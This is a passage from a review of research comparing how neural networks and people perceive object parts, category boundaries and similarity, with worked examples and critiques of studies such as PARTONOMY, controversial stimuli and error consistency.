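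One of those nine experiments involved parts. People notice a change in the relation between two parts, such as a piece moving from above another to below it, more readily than a shift that changes the positions but keeps the relation. The networks didn't show this difference, even though Biscione and colleagues chose the layer with the largest effect in each network. The networks were more like people when part of a shape was hidden. They represented a partly covered shape as more similar to the complete shape than to one with a notch cut out, though the pattern varied between layers. Jacob and colleagues had found no human-like treatment of covered objects in the networks they tested.

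### Can networks learn parts without labels?

If a network tends to lose track of parts, one remedy is to build a hierarchy into it. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues tried this with Slot Attention, a method in which a fixed number of slots compete for the patches of a picture, and each slot ends up with a group of patches. The network learns to reconstruct the patch representations from the slots, without being given the correct groups.

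Two versions of the model build on a small DINOv2. The top-down version divides the picture into seven objects and then each object into four parts. The bottom-up version starts with 32 parts and groups them into seven objects. Both were tested on PACO, a dataset in which people have outlined everyday objects and their parts.

With a required overlap of at least 0.5, the top-down version located only 2.2% of the parts and the bottom-up version only 1.7%. But of the located parts whose object assignment could be checked, the top-down version assigned 96.2% to the right object and the bottom-up version 97.7%.

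For every 10,000 parts that people had outlined, the top-down version located about 221. The researchers could check the assignment only if the network's object also matched one that people had outlined, which it did for only 73 of those parts. The network assigned about 70 of the 73 to the right object. The high percentage therefore applies to less than 1% of the outlined parts, and probably the easiest ones. It is also high because the top-down version looks for parts only inside a region it has already marked as an object, so a part it locates will usually belong to the right one.

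Small parts are hard to match, since a segment that is off by a patch or two may fall below the required overlap. But the networks were not especially good at finding whole objects in PACO either. An ordinary version of the method, with 35 slots and no hierarchy, matched the outlined objects better than both hierarchical versions did.

The groups were still useful for answering questions about pictures. A language model was right 48.6% of the time using only the top-down version's parts, compared with 47.5% using seven ordinary slots and 49.3% using DINOv2's patches with no grouping. So the slots kept a lot of information about the scene even though they didn't divide it where people do, but grouping gave no overall advantage.

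Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues think that the training objective is partly responsible. Many different groupings allow a good reconstruction, so the objective doesn't favor dividing a chair into seat and legs over dividing it into other regions. They also suspect that still pictures contain too little information about parts. Children sit on chairs, see them move and hear people talk about them. PSI learned from video, so its success with laptop lids is consistent with this.

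### Do multimodal models know where the parts are?

Models that combine vision with language are trained on a lot of text about parts. *PARTONOMY* (Blume, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models could also find the parts in a picture. The core of the benchmark has 1,068 pictures of 534 kinds of object, many of them specialised, with 862 kinds of part. For example, a model has to choose which of five lists, such as "wings, a propulsion component and a spraying rig", gives the visible parts of an agricultural airplane, and then mark each part.

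The researchers tested their own model, PLUM, and open models that can draw segments as well as write. They then trained all the models further on questions of this kind about other pictures. The table gives the average overlap with the correct parts and how often each model chose the right list, both in percent. Guessing would pick the right list 20% of the time.

| Model | Overlap before | Overlap after | Right list before | Right list after |
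|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-13B | 5.9 | 33.6 | 21.9 | 30.7 |
| PixelLM-13B | 6.8 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 16.5 |
| GLaMM | 5.3 | 36.6 | 48.6 | 30.1 |
| PLUM | 14.5 | 36.2 | 60.2 | 42.1 |

Before the extra training, GLaMM chose the right list nearly half the time but could hardly mark any of the parts. Afterwards it marked them much better but chose the right list less often. Naming an object's parts and finding them in a picture are evidently separate abilities in these models. Blume and colleagues note that models sometimes list parts from memory, such as a fin for a fish, without checking whether the picture shows them.

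The models may have represented the parts despite their low scores before training. Some models often drew nothing because they failed to produce the special symbol that starts a segment. They had also seen part outlines in earlier training, so the later gains may come partly from learning how to respond. But two other segmentation models that were given the correct part names still reached only 11.5% and 13.5%, which suggests that finding the parts was itself hard.

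These models are now well behind the best available, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do. The separation between naming parts and locating them is more likely to matter for later work, because it means a fluent description of an object's parts is poor evidence that a model has located them.

### Do people always use the exact outline?

So far, the correct answer has been an accurate outline, but people may not use one when they predict how objects will collide. Game engines often draw an object in detail but calculate its collisions with a simpler shape, and some psychologists think people do something similar.

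Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning*, compared segmentation networks with people. They used an earlier experiment in which 178 people watched one irregular polygon move towards another. The second polygon disappeared, and people pressed a key when they thought the two had touched. In half the videos, the moving polygon headed for a notch in the second one, and in the rest it headed for a side that bulged outwards. The true collision times were the same in both halves.

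On average, people pressed the key 31 milliseconds earlier for notches, as if the notches were partly filled in. At a hypothetical speed of 100 pixels per second, if a notch were filled in by three pixels, people would expect the collision 30 milliseconds earlier.

Gizdov and colleagues trained 16 networks from four families to segment similar polygons. At different stages of training, they took each network's segments, moved them at the true speed and recorded when they first overlapped. They then calculated the same difference as for people,

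$$\Delta = t_{\text{bulge}} - t_{\text{notch}},$$

where $t$ is the predicted time of the collision.

Early in training, the networks filled the notches too much, and $\Delta$ was larger than for people. By the end, they traced the notches closely, and $\Delta$ was smaller than for people. Every network matched people best at some stage in between, and larger networks usually reached that stage sooner. The smallest SegFormer was closest to people at step 202 of 945 and the largest at step 102. The researchers chose the best stage using half of the participants and tested it on the other half, where the best networks were within 5 to 8 milliseconds of the human effect.

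A match somewhere in the middle was almost inevitable, though, because a network whose effect starts too large and ends too small has to pass close to the human value on the way. Simple geometry fits the human data just as well. When Gizdov and colleagues filled the narrow gaps in the exact outlines using a standard image-processing operation, adjusted to the human data, the error was only 1.6 milliseconds. Filling the notches completely overshot the human effect by 413 milliseconds, so people seem to fill them only slightly.

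The networks' training suggests one way such shapes could arise. The networks learned the outward corners first and the notches last, without any data on human behaviour. This order also predicts the result of a second experiment, in which 50 people had to notice a small triangle added to a polygon. People missed the triangle more often inside a notch than on a bulge, and for most of training the networks' segments also changed less when it was in a notch.

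The comparison covers only flat polygons and an average effect. In people, the effect grew from 21 to 53 milliseconds as the time before the collision increased, which the networks couldn't reproduce because they saw only a single still picture. The results also don't show that a fully trained network has a worse concept of an object than a half-trained one. People need a key's exact outline to recognise it but only a rough outline to catch it, so a network could match people on one task and differ on the other.

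## Do networks draw category boundaries where people draw them?

A network can trace the outline of a bowl perfectly and still call it a cup, because finding an object's edges in a picture is a separate task from deciding which objects belong to a category. Pictures of typical members can't show where a category ends.

Suppose two classifiers sort vessels by the ratio of width to height. Classifier A labels a vessel a cup if the ratio is below 1.2 and a bowl otherwise. Classifier B uses the same rule with a threshold of 1.8. The test pictures show ordinary cups, with ratios from 0.8 to 1.1, and ordinary bowls, with ratios from 2 to 3, so both classifiers label every picture correctly. But A would label a vessel with a ratio of 1.5 a bowl, while B would label it a cup. If most people switch from cup to bowl at about 1.7, B's boundary is much closer to theirs, which the test can't show because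 it has no pictures of vessels with ratios between the two thresholds.

Real test sets have the same weakness. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, point out that accurate classifiers must mostly agree on pictures like the ones they learned from, whatever features they use. They imagine a network that separates pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the picture, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. The class-boundary triplets in Levels don't solve this problem, so researchers have turned to pictures that lie between categories.

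### Stretching near a boundary

People can tell two things apart more easily when a category boundary falls between them, an effect psychologists call categorical perception. In 1957, Liberman and colleagues made artificial speech sounds that went from "ba" to "da" in equal physical steps. American listeners could tell a "ba" from a "da" more easily than they could tell apart two "ba" sounds that differed by the same physical amount. Psychologists have also found the effect with colours between blue and green and with pictures that morph one familiar face into another.

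Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, looked for the same effect in networks. To make pictures between a 4 and a 9, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. They moved in small steps from the code of a 4 to the code of a 9 and rebuilt a picture at each step. This produced a sequence of plausible handwritten digits, whereas blending the two pictures pixel by pixel would only have laid one on top of the other. They then measured the distance between a classifier's representations of neighbouring pictures in the sequence.

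Before training, the distances were about the same all along the sequence. After training, they peaked where the classifier switched from 4 to 9. Across many such sequences, the peak was more pronounced in deeper layers. A network trained on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs showed a similar pattern when dogs morphed into cats. In its early layers, the distance was largest where a tongue stuck out of a mouth. In its last hidden layer, only pictures on opposite sides of the cat–dog boundary were far enough apart to distinguish.

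The explanation comes from information theory. A classifier gains little by distinguishing two obvious 4s, but near the boundary a small change in the picture can change the right answer. For a noisy network with many units, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal derived a cost of imperfect coding,

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\,F_{\text{cat}}(x) \,/\, F_{\text{code}}(x)\,\right],$$

where $x$ is a position along the sequence and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over all pictures, so common ones count for more. $F_{\text{cat}}$ measures how sharply the probability of the category changes at $x$, and $F_{\text{code}}$ how sharply the network's activity changes there. The cost is low when the network is most sensitive where the category changes fastest.

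Suppose half of all pictures lie near a boundary, where $F_{\text{cat}}$ is 9, and half lie well inside a category, where it is 1. The network has 10 units of sensitivity to divide between the two regions. An equal split gives a loss of 0.5. Putting 7.5 units near the boundary and 2.5 inside the category lowers the loss to 0.4, so the network does better when it stretches its representation near the boundary.

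In *Category learning in deep neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) showed that minimising the usual training penalty for wrong labels, averaged over all possible data, also maximises the information the network's activity carries about the category. They found, unexpectedly, that the sensitivity this predicts is generally greatest near the category boundary rather than exactly on it, although the shift is usually small.

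Any good classifier should therefore show some stretching, wherever its boundaries are. Vessel classifier A could stretch around 1.2 and B around 1.8, and both would show categorical perception. The averaged digit results can't reveal a misplaced boundary either, because the researchers lined up all the curves at the point where the classifier itself switched. To compare boundary locations, researchers need people and networks to label the same sequence.

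### Convex categories

Human and network categories may also both be convex, meaning that anything between two members of a category is also a member. If two shades are red, for example, the shades between them should be red too. Peter Gärdenfors, who developed the theory of conceptual spaces, proposed that natural human concepts have this property. *Spaces in the Brain* describes convexity as remarkably regular in categories of colour, taste and vowels.

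Convexity also fits the way people rank members of a category. People judge robins to be more typical birds than penguins, and a convex region has a centre from which to measure how typical something is, as *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning* explains. Conversely, if people put each thing in the category whose most typical member is nearest, the resulting categories will be convex.

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, measured convexity inside networks in two ways:

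- **Straight lines.** They took two inputs that a network put in the same category and marked ten evenly spaced points on the line between their representations at one layer. They fed these points through the rest of the network and counted how many stayed in the category. If eight did, the pair scored 0.8.
- **Paths through the data.** They linked each input to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest path between two members of a category and calculated what share of the inputs along the way belonged to it. This version allows for curved regions.

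Researchers tested networks for photographs, speech, text, body movement and images of blood cells. In all five domains, the path scores were well above those for randomly assigned labels, and further training on labels generally raised convexity.

The paper also reports that the more convex a category was before that training, the better the network tended to recognise it afterwards. It calls this association strong, but the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.24, so convexity accounted for about 5% of the variation. The straight-line score at the last layer is uninformative, because the final step of a standard classifier always divides the space into convex regions.

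A convex category can still have its boundary in the wrong place. Both vessel classifiers have convex categories, since any vessel whose ratio falls between those of two cups is also classified as a cup.

In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024) examined whether convexity goes along with human-like similarities in vision transformers, using 27 broad categories of THINGS objects. Convexity and odd-one-out accuracy rose together in the first half of the networks' layers. In the late layers of networks trained further on ImageNet labels, convexity kept rising while accuracy fell.

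Raising either odd-one-out accuracy or convexity did not reliably raise the other. When the researchers fitted a linear transformation to people's choices, accuracy at the last layer rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points and convexity by 3.1. Further training on ImageNet labels raised convexity by 26.9 points but accuracy by only 0.6. In one large network, convexity rose from 20% to 72% while accuracy fell from 37.0% to 36.3%. Training on labels seems to gather the members of each category into a tidier region without placing the regions where people would, so a network could still put fruit next to lizards.

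### Pictures that make networks disagree

Golan and colleagues tested boundaries more directly by making pictures that two networks classify differently. A person's answer can't match both networks, so it must count against at least one.

For networks A and B and two categories, such as 7 and 3, they gave each picture the score

$$c = \min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1-p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1-p_B(7)\,\},$$

where $p_A(7)$ is the probability that network A gives to the picture containing a 7. If A gives 0.95 to 7 and 0.05 to 3, while B gives 0.10 to 7 and 0.90 to 3, the score is 0.90. If B also sees a 7 and gives 3 only 0.05, the score falls to 0.05 or less. The researchers started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step to raise the score, treating 0.75 as enough.

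In their first experiment, the researchers compared nine networks that read handwritten digits. They used 20 pictures for each of the 36 pairs of networks, along with 100 ordinary digits. Thirty people rated how likely each picture was to contain each digit, and they could give high ratings to several digits or to none. The networks could do the same, because the researchers gave each digit its own yes-or-no output.

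When the researchers generated pictures that two ordinary classifiers would label differently, the results often looked meaningless to people, although one network confidently detected a 7 and the other a 3. Both networks therefore disagreed with human judgment. Even a classifier that had also been trained on pictures without digits found digits in such patterns.

A generative network predicted people's ratings best. It learns what pictures of each digit look like, then picks the digit whose model best accounts for the new picture. But on the 100 ordinary digits alone, standard classifiers predicted the ratings better.

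The second experiment used seven networks and ten categories of small photographs, with 60 people in total. The best network overall had learned both to name pictures and to judge how plausible they were as pictures. On ordinary photographs, a version of VGG-16 did best. No network in either experiment reached the noise ceiling.

Rankings based on ordinary pictures would therefore have favoured the wrong networks for predicting people's answers to strange pictures. But because the search began with noise and didn't have to produce realistic pictures, many of the disagreements concern the boundary between digits and meaningless patterns, and they are weaker evidence of where a 3 becomes a 7. The networks were also small and are now old, so their scores can't be used to predict how current models would do.

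### Pictures that divide people

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made more natural pictures for this purpose in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They used a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture step by step. The model had learned from real handwritten digits, so its pictures still looked like handwriting. The researchers steered it towards pictures that left one classifier evenly split between two digits, or that led two classifiers to give different, confident answers. If people's boundaries are in the same places, people should also disagree about which digit these pictures show.

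After excluding participants who failed simple checks, Wei and colleagues had 116,715 answers from 246 people, covering 19,943 pictures. They counted a picture as a success if at least 80% of the answers went to the two intended digits and each digit received at least 10%. This standard is generous because each picture had only about six answers on average, and a picture with six answers would count even if five people said 3 and one said 7.

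People mostly chose one or both of the intended digits for nearly 80% of the pictures, and they disagreed with one another on more than half of the pictures. But pictures at a network's boundary between two digits divided people between those digits much more often for some pairs than for others. This happened more than 35% of the time for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but less than 3% of the time for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8.

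A better test of where a network draws its boundaries is whether it is unsure about the same pictures that people disagree on. For one of the classifiers, a small version of VGG, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and people's disagreement was only 0.08. After the researchers trained it on people's answers, the correlation was 0.74 on pictures kept out of training. Including more easy digits, about which people and networks are both certain, would probably have raised the first figure. But the mix of digits can't explain the improvement, because both figures come from the same kind of picture.

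This training also improved the networks' predictions of people's answers to the boundary pictures by about 20%, while accuracy on ordinary digits hardly changed. As with the two vessel classifiers, an ordinary accuracy test would barely have revealed that the boundaries had moved a long way.

Wei and colleagues then adjusted networks to individual participants and used them to make pictures on which two particular people should disagree. In a test with 18 people, the success rate rose by about 3% compared with the general set. Among the successes, the share in which each person gave the answer intended for them rose by about 12%. These effects are small, but they suggest that the human boundary is partly an average of boundaries that differ from person to person.

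### Is a cow-shaped mug an animal?

Some real objects lie between categories. Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, collected nine sets of three pictures. Each set had an animal, an ordinary object and a lookalike, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug. People arranged all 27 pictures on a screen by similarity.

The researchers compared these arrangements, and the last layers of two ImageNet classifiers, with two predictions. One groups the lookalikes with the objects because they aren't alive, and the other groups them with the animals because they look like animals. The table gives the correlations.

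| | Lookalikes grouped with objects | Lookalikes grouped with animals |
|---|---|---|
| People's judgments | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.55 | −0.01 |

Like people, the networks drew the main boundary between animals and objects, although nobody had trained them specifically to do so. People also took account of the resemblance between the mug and the cow, but the networks' last layers didn't reflect it.

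In brain scans, however, the part of the visual cortex that represents objects responded to a cow-shaped mug more as it did to a cow than to a mug, even when participants had to say whether the picture showed a living animal. Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, recorded electrical activity from the scalp to find out when this happens. The earliest responses to lookalikes were very similar to the responses to animals, and signals that reflected what the objects really were came later and were weaker.

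The human boundary could be the one in the early visual response or the one in considered judgment. The judgment is probably the better guide to what people mean by "animal", since hardly anyone would say that a mug is alive.

In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) asked what would make a network group lookalikes with animals, as the visual cortex does. They tested several networks on 99 pictures. All the networks in the table except CLIP are versions of AlexNet.

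| Network | Grouped with objects | Grouped with animals |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Trained on restyled pictures to favour shape | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Trained on EcoSet | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Trained further to separate animals from objects | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| CLIP | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Trained further to label lookalikes as animals | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Trained further to label lookalikes as objects | 0.70 | 0.13 |

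Only explicit training produced the grouping found in the visual cortex. The paper treats that grouping as the human one, but people's similarity judgments in the 2019 experiment tended toward the opposite grouping. In one respect, CLIP seems closer to those judgments than the ordinary classifiers are, because it registered both what the lookalikes were and what they resembled. A captioning program built on CLIP described the cow-shaped mug as "a coffee cup with a cow on it".

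### Do people and networks fail on the same pictures?

Researchers can also compare boundaries by looking at mistakes. Error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced for comparing networks with people, measures whether two observers get the same pictures wrong more often than chance would predict. It marks each answer as right or wrong and calculates

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}},$$

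where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

Suppose a person and a network are each right on 80% of the pictures. By chance, both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so $p_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.68. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 84%, $\kappa$ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two observers are equally accurate, as here, a $\kappa$ of 0.5 is what we would expect if the network copied the person's answers half the time and otherwise answered independently.

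The measure is harder to interpret when accuracies differ. Suppose the person is right on 95% of the pictures and the network on 60%. Even if the network fails on every picture the person fails on, the two can both be right or both be wrong on at most 65% of the pictures. They would agree on 59% by chance, so the highest possible $\kappa$ is about 0.15. A low score may therefore mean only that the network makes more mistakes. Two people usually have similar accuracies, and this alone tends to make people look more consistent with one another than with networks.

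Klein and colleagues also found that the published consistency values were much less certain than they looked. They re-examined a well-known comparison of 52 networks with people, typically four to six people at a time, on pictures with 17 kinds of distortion. In that comparison, human–human and human–network consistency differed by roughly 0.2. In their simulations, the 95% confidence interval for a single pair of observers was also about 0.2 wide, even with 400 pictures.

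Averaging over many conditions reduces the uncertainty. The general difference between people and networks held up in the reanalysis, but many of the differences between networks did not. The same problem affected the error-consistency scores in Brain-Score, so a network's exact place in such a ranking means little.

Klein and colleagues recommend using pictures that people get right about half the time. Error consistency then equals the share of answers a network appears to copy, regardless of the network's accuracy. These pictures are also more likely than typical examples to lie near people's category boundaries. But error consistency doesn't depend on which mistake each observer made. If a person takes a wolf for a husky and the network takes it for a snowplough, this still counts as agreement.

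### A different label or a different concept?

Error consistency also relies on the dataset's labels to define mistakes, and some of those labels are conventions. Suppose a photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse is labeled "keyboard", and a network answers "mouse". That counts as an error, but a person might have given the same answer. Golan and colleagues note that many networks treat each picture as having exactly one correct category, while people may see several or none. Their rating scale avoided this problem by letting people indicate several categories or none.

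A convention can also determine where the boundary lies. Whether a cow-shaped mug should be labelled "animal" depends on what the labels are for. A toy shop might file it under animals and a kitchen shop under mugs. Duyck and colleagues in effect tried both conventions on one network by retraining only its last two layers, and the last two rows of their table show that the grouping reversed. The earlier layers did not change, so they must already have contained enough information to draw the boundary either way.

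Researchers can use this kind of retraining to separate the two explanations. They would show the network some doubtful cases with the labels that most people give, adjust only its last layer, and test it on new doubtful cases. Suppose vessel classifier A switches at 1.2 because the people who labelled its training pictures did. A few examples should be enough to move its boundary to 1.7, and it would then agree with most people about new vessels. If it relied on handles instead, and its representation contained nothing about width, no adjustment to the last layer would stop it from calling a wide soup bowl with handles a cup.

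## How much do people differ among themselves?

Real people vary more than those in the example of the two invented vessel classifiers, where people mostly switch from "cup" to "bowl" at the same ratio of width to height. In 1973 the linguist William Labov found that the boundary between cups and bowls differed from person to person, most of all for unusual vessels, as Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recount in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*.

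Any test of whether a network divides the visual world as people do assumes that people divide it in the same way as each other. *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on the dimensions behind the THINGS judgments, treats it as a finding that people "share a mental representation of objects". But those dimensions came from the pooled choices of many participants, and pooling yields one set of dimensions whether or not any single participant has them.

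### How many concepts of a finch are there?

Marti and colleagues looked for differences between people that pooling their answers would hide. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States, half to judge ten common animals and half to judge ten politicians. Each person got one target, such as a finch, and 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Everyone answered each question twice, and guessed each time how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

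People repeated their own answers 88% of the time, so most of them were not guessing. The researchers then sorted the people who had judged the same word into groups with similar answers. Their method prefers few groups. Before it sees any answers, it gives a particular division of $n$ people into groups of sizes $x_1, \dots, x_k$ the probability

$$P = \frac{\prod_{i=1}^{k}(x_i-1)!}{n!}.$$

For four people, a single group has a prior probability of 6/24, and any particular split into two pairs has 1/24. The split becomes more probable than the single group only if the answers are more than six times as likely under it. The method also allows members of one group to differ from each other about as often as people contradict themselves, so that careless answers don't create new groups.

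In samples of up to 100 people per word, the method found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The chance that two randomly chosen people held the same version was about 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

People didn't realize how much their agreement with others varied. They guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with them, and the guess hardly changed as the true share rose from almost none to about 80%. A researcher who labels doubtful pictures by intuition is probably just as overconfident.

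Marti and colleagues report that two people agreed on average only 50% of the time, with a range of 33% to 62% across words. These figures can't be the plain share of matching answers. If a share $p$ of people choose the penguin, two random people agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is one half when opinion splits evenly and higher otherwise. The 50% is therefore not comparable with the 88%.

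The groups also don't show that people disagree about which birds are finches. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about the same animals and politicians. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. People who disagree about that would still identify the same animals as seals.

### Disagreement about clear cases

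People might disagree about a label because the object lies near the boundary of a concept, or because their concepts differ. If their concepts differ, they should disagree about clear examples too. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, using cartoon faces with eight adjustable features.

The first 253 participants worked in chains, each adjusting one feature of a face to make it happier, sadder or more ambiguous before passing it on. Another 684 people rated 1,028 of the resulting faces for six emotions. When the researchers combined these ratings into positive and negative feeling, people disagreed most about the ambiguous faces (the average distance between two people was 0.88, against 0.72 for the happy faces). But their ratings of how happy a face looked varied more for the happy faces than for the ambiguous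 ones.

That second result is weaker evidence for different concepts than it may seem. People could all agree that a face is happy and still put the slider in different places. Liu and colleagues adjusted for each person's use of the scale, which reduces this problem, but a yes-or-no question would test the category more directly.

### Different names, similar likenesses

Languages also divide objects differently. English separates seats for one person (chairs) from seats for several (sofas), while Chinese separates hard seats (*yizi*) from upholstered ones (*shafa*). An upholstered armchair is therefore a chair in English but a *shafa* in Chinese.

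In 1999, Malt, Sloman and colleagues tested whether people who name objects differently also judge their similarity differently. They asked speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese to name 60 everyday containers, such as bottles and jars, and to judge how similar the containers were. The three groups divided the containers quite differently by name, but their similarity judgments were much alike.

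Speakers of two languages can largely agree on how similar containers are to one another and still divide them into different named categories, so similarity judgments don't determine category boundaries. A network could likewise match people's similarity judgments closely and still misjudge which objects count as bottles, or it could learn the English boundary and disagree with Chinese speakers. Similarity is the better candidate for a standard that people share across languages. A test of boundaries has to specify which language's categories it uses, and the labels in ImageNet and THINGS are English.

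*Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) likewise cites work in which people's conceptual structure stayed consistent across cultures, while language models' structure changed with the task. This is compatible with people within a country having different versions of "finch", because the national averages will still agree if every country has roughly the same mixture of versions.

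### Is a mismatch an earlier stage?

Children and other primates also group things differently from adults. In *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025) propose that a network which fails to match adults might therefore resemble a younger or evolutionarily older mind. They gave over 200 trained networks the same tasks as macaques, US adults and children, and the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of Bolivia. The tasks required matching a picture to a sample, first by visual and semantic similarity, then by the regularity of shapes, and finally by relations.

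As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' and monkeys' choices both differed more from those of adults. The networks' similarity matrices still shared some structure with those of every human group. The researchers infer that the networks and people use partly overlapping strategies.

This doesn't yet place the networks at an earlier stage, because a monkey and a network can both differ from adults while making different mistakes from each other. If the networks were at a childhood stage, their errors should match children's, trial by trial, better than they match adults'. The one-page abstract reports no such comparison. A second version, *Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (2025), adds that larger models sometimes did better on shapes and relations, but that size could harm the match with human semantic structure. A network that becomes more like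 adults in one respect and less like them in another is not following a single path of development.

Results from children are also hard to fit to this idea. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 on pictures with noise or distortions. Even the 4- to 6-year-olds recognised the objects better than networks trained on ImageNet did. When shape and texture conflicted, children went by shape, like adults. The conflict pictures came from the set that Burgert, Kim and their colleagues criticise, but the results with noise and distortions don't depend on that set. If these networks resemble any stage of human development, it is probably one before age four. Huber and colleagues cite evidence that children shift from relying on local features to relying on overall shape in their first two years.

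Brain scans provide evidence from an earlier age. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, showed pictures of 12 kinds of thing to awake infants in a scanner. They compared the similarity matrix for the ventral visual cortex, which includes areas that represent objects, with one that only separates animate from inanimate things. With size, colour and other visual features controlled for, the correlation was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. The division between animate and inanimate things is therefore present by two months and sharpens with age.

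A network's similarities also matched the infants', which suggests that visual experience alone could supply much of this early structure. But this match doesn't mean that the network would develop as a child does if it were trained further. In the Levels tests, larger classifiers were worse than smaller ones at the broad distinctions that became clearer in children.

The idea of stages would be more plausible if monkeys, children and adults all lay on one scale. Li, Boni and colleagues (2026) tested this with shapes in *Continuity in geometric intuition between humans and monkeys*. An earlier study had found that people, unlike baboons, spot the odd shape out more easily when it is regular, and suggested that only people encode shapes by rules such as "has parallel sides". Li, Boni and colleagues estimated how much each group's choices depended on such symbolic features and how much on features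 from the late layer of a network modelled on the visual system.

All the groups used both kinds of features. In the odd-shape task, the weight on symbolic features was 1.06 for Himba adults from Namibia, 0.65 for preschoolers and 0.62 for monkeys. In a matching task, it was 0.51 for Tsimane' adults, 0.89 for preschoolers and 0.50 for monkeys, although the estimates for the two human groups overlap. The groups differ in degree, as the researchers argue, but their order depends on the task. A network's position between monkeys and adults would presumably depend on the task too.

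### One person, several answers

A single person's judgments also change with the instructions. The THINGS participants were told to focus on the object, while people in the red panda comparison were told to ignore appearance. Someone focusing on the object may group a red fire engine with a bus, but may group it with a tomato when asked which pictures look most alike. Born and colleagues list other influences, including the other pictures in view, the person's goals and what the person has just seen.

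Their model takes account of one of these, a context picture. The 15% improvement they report is relative, so it is smaller in percentage points. The table gives the percentage of people's choices that each network matched, for the original networks and for versions already retrained with AligNet.

| Network | Unadjusted | Adjusted, without context | Adjusted, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
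| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| ViT | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| DINOv2 with AligNet | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP with AligNet | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| ViT with AligNet | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

Context added 7 to 10 points in every row. AligNet had already made these networks' arrangement more human-like, but context still helped almost as much. This suggests that no fixed arrangement, however well fitted, would have matched these choices as well as one that changes with context.

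The way the researchers built the triplets probably inflates the gain, though. In each triplet, the odd one out is the picture that people hadn't picked as like the context picture. A model that sees the context can therefore often find the answer by picking the picture least like it. If the context is a deer and the triplet is a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe, the model can pick the canoe because it is least like the deer, even if the similarity between the dog and the cart never changes. Born and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may have introduced regularities of its own. A cleaner test would show people the same triplet in several contexts and ask them directly for the odd one out.

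### The average person

Marti and colleagues credit Tucker and Messick with warning in 1963 that the "average person" in such data may not resemble any actual participant. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each judge the same three triplets, and can sort each triplet by kind or by looks. Ann goes by looks only on the first triplet, Ben only on the second and Carla only on the third. Two of the three people therefore go by kind on every triplet, so the majority answer is always by kind, even though no one person answered that way all three times.

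A network that always groups by kind matches the majority on every triplet. A network that answers exactly like Ann matches the majority on two triplets out of three, so it ranks lower, although it behaves like a real person and the first network doesn't.

Studies often score models against the majority human answer. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), which compares language models with people, uses 2,555 word triplets, each judged by at least 17 people. It takes the majority answer for each triplet and drops the 16 ties. A triplet on which people split nine to eight therefore counts as much as one on which all 17 agree.

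Variation between people doesn't account for the largest mismatches between networks and people. On the broad triplets in Levels, for example, the classifier ViT-L was far below human agreement. The variation matters more when a network is a few points short of the human figure, or when two networks are a few points apart.

### Testing against the range of people

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose a test that keeps individuals separate, in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. They designed it mainly for brain recordings, but it works for behaviour too. With $X_i$ for person $i$'s responses, $X_m$ for the model's and $M$ for a measure of the distance between two sets of responses, it compares

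$$\Delta_{\text{people}} = \{M(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\} \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{M(X_m, X_i)\}.$$

The model passes if a statistical test can't distinguish the two sets of distances and the model's are not systematically larger or otherwise different.

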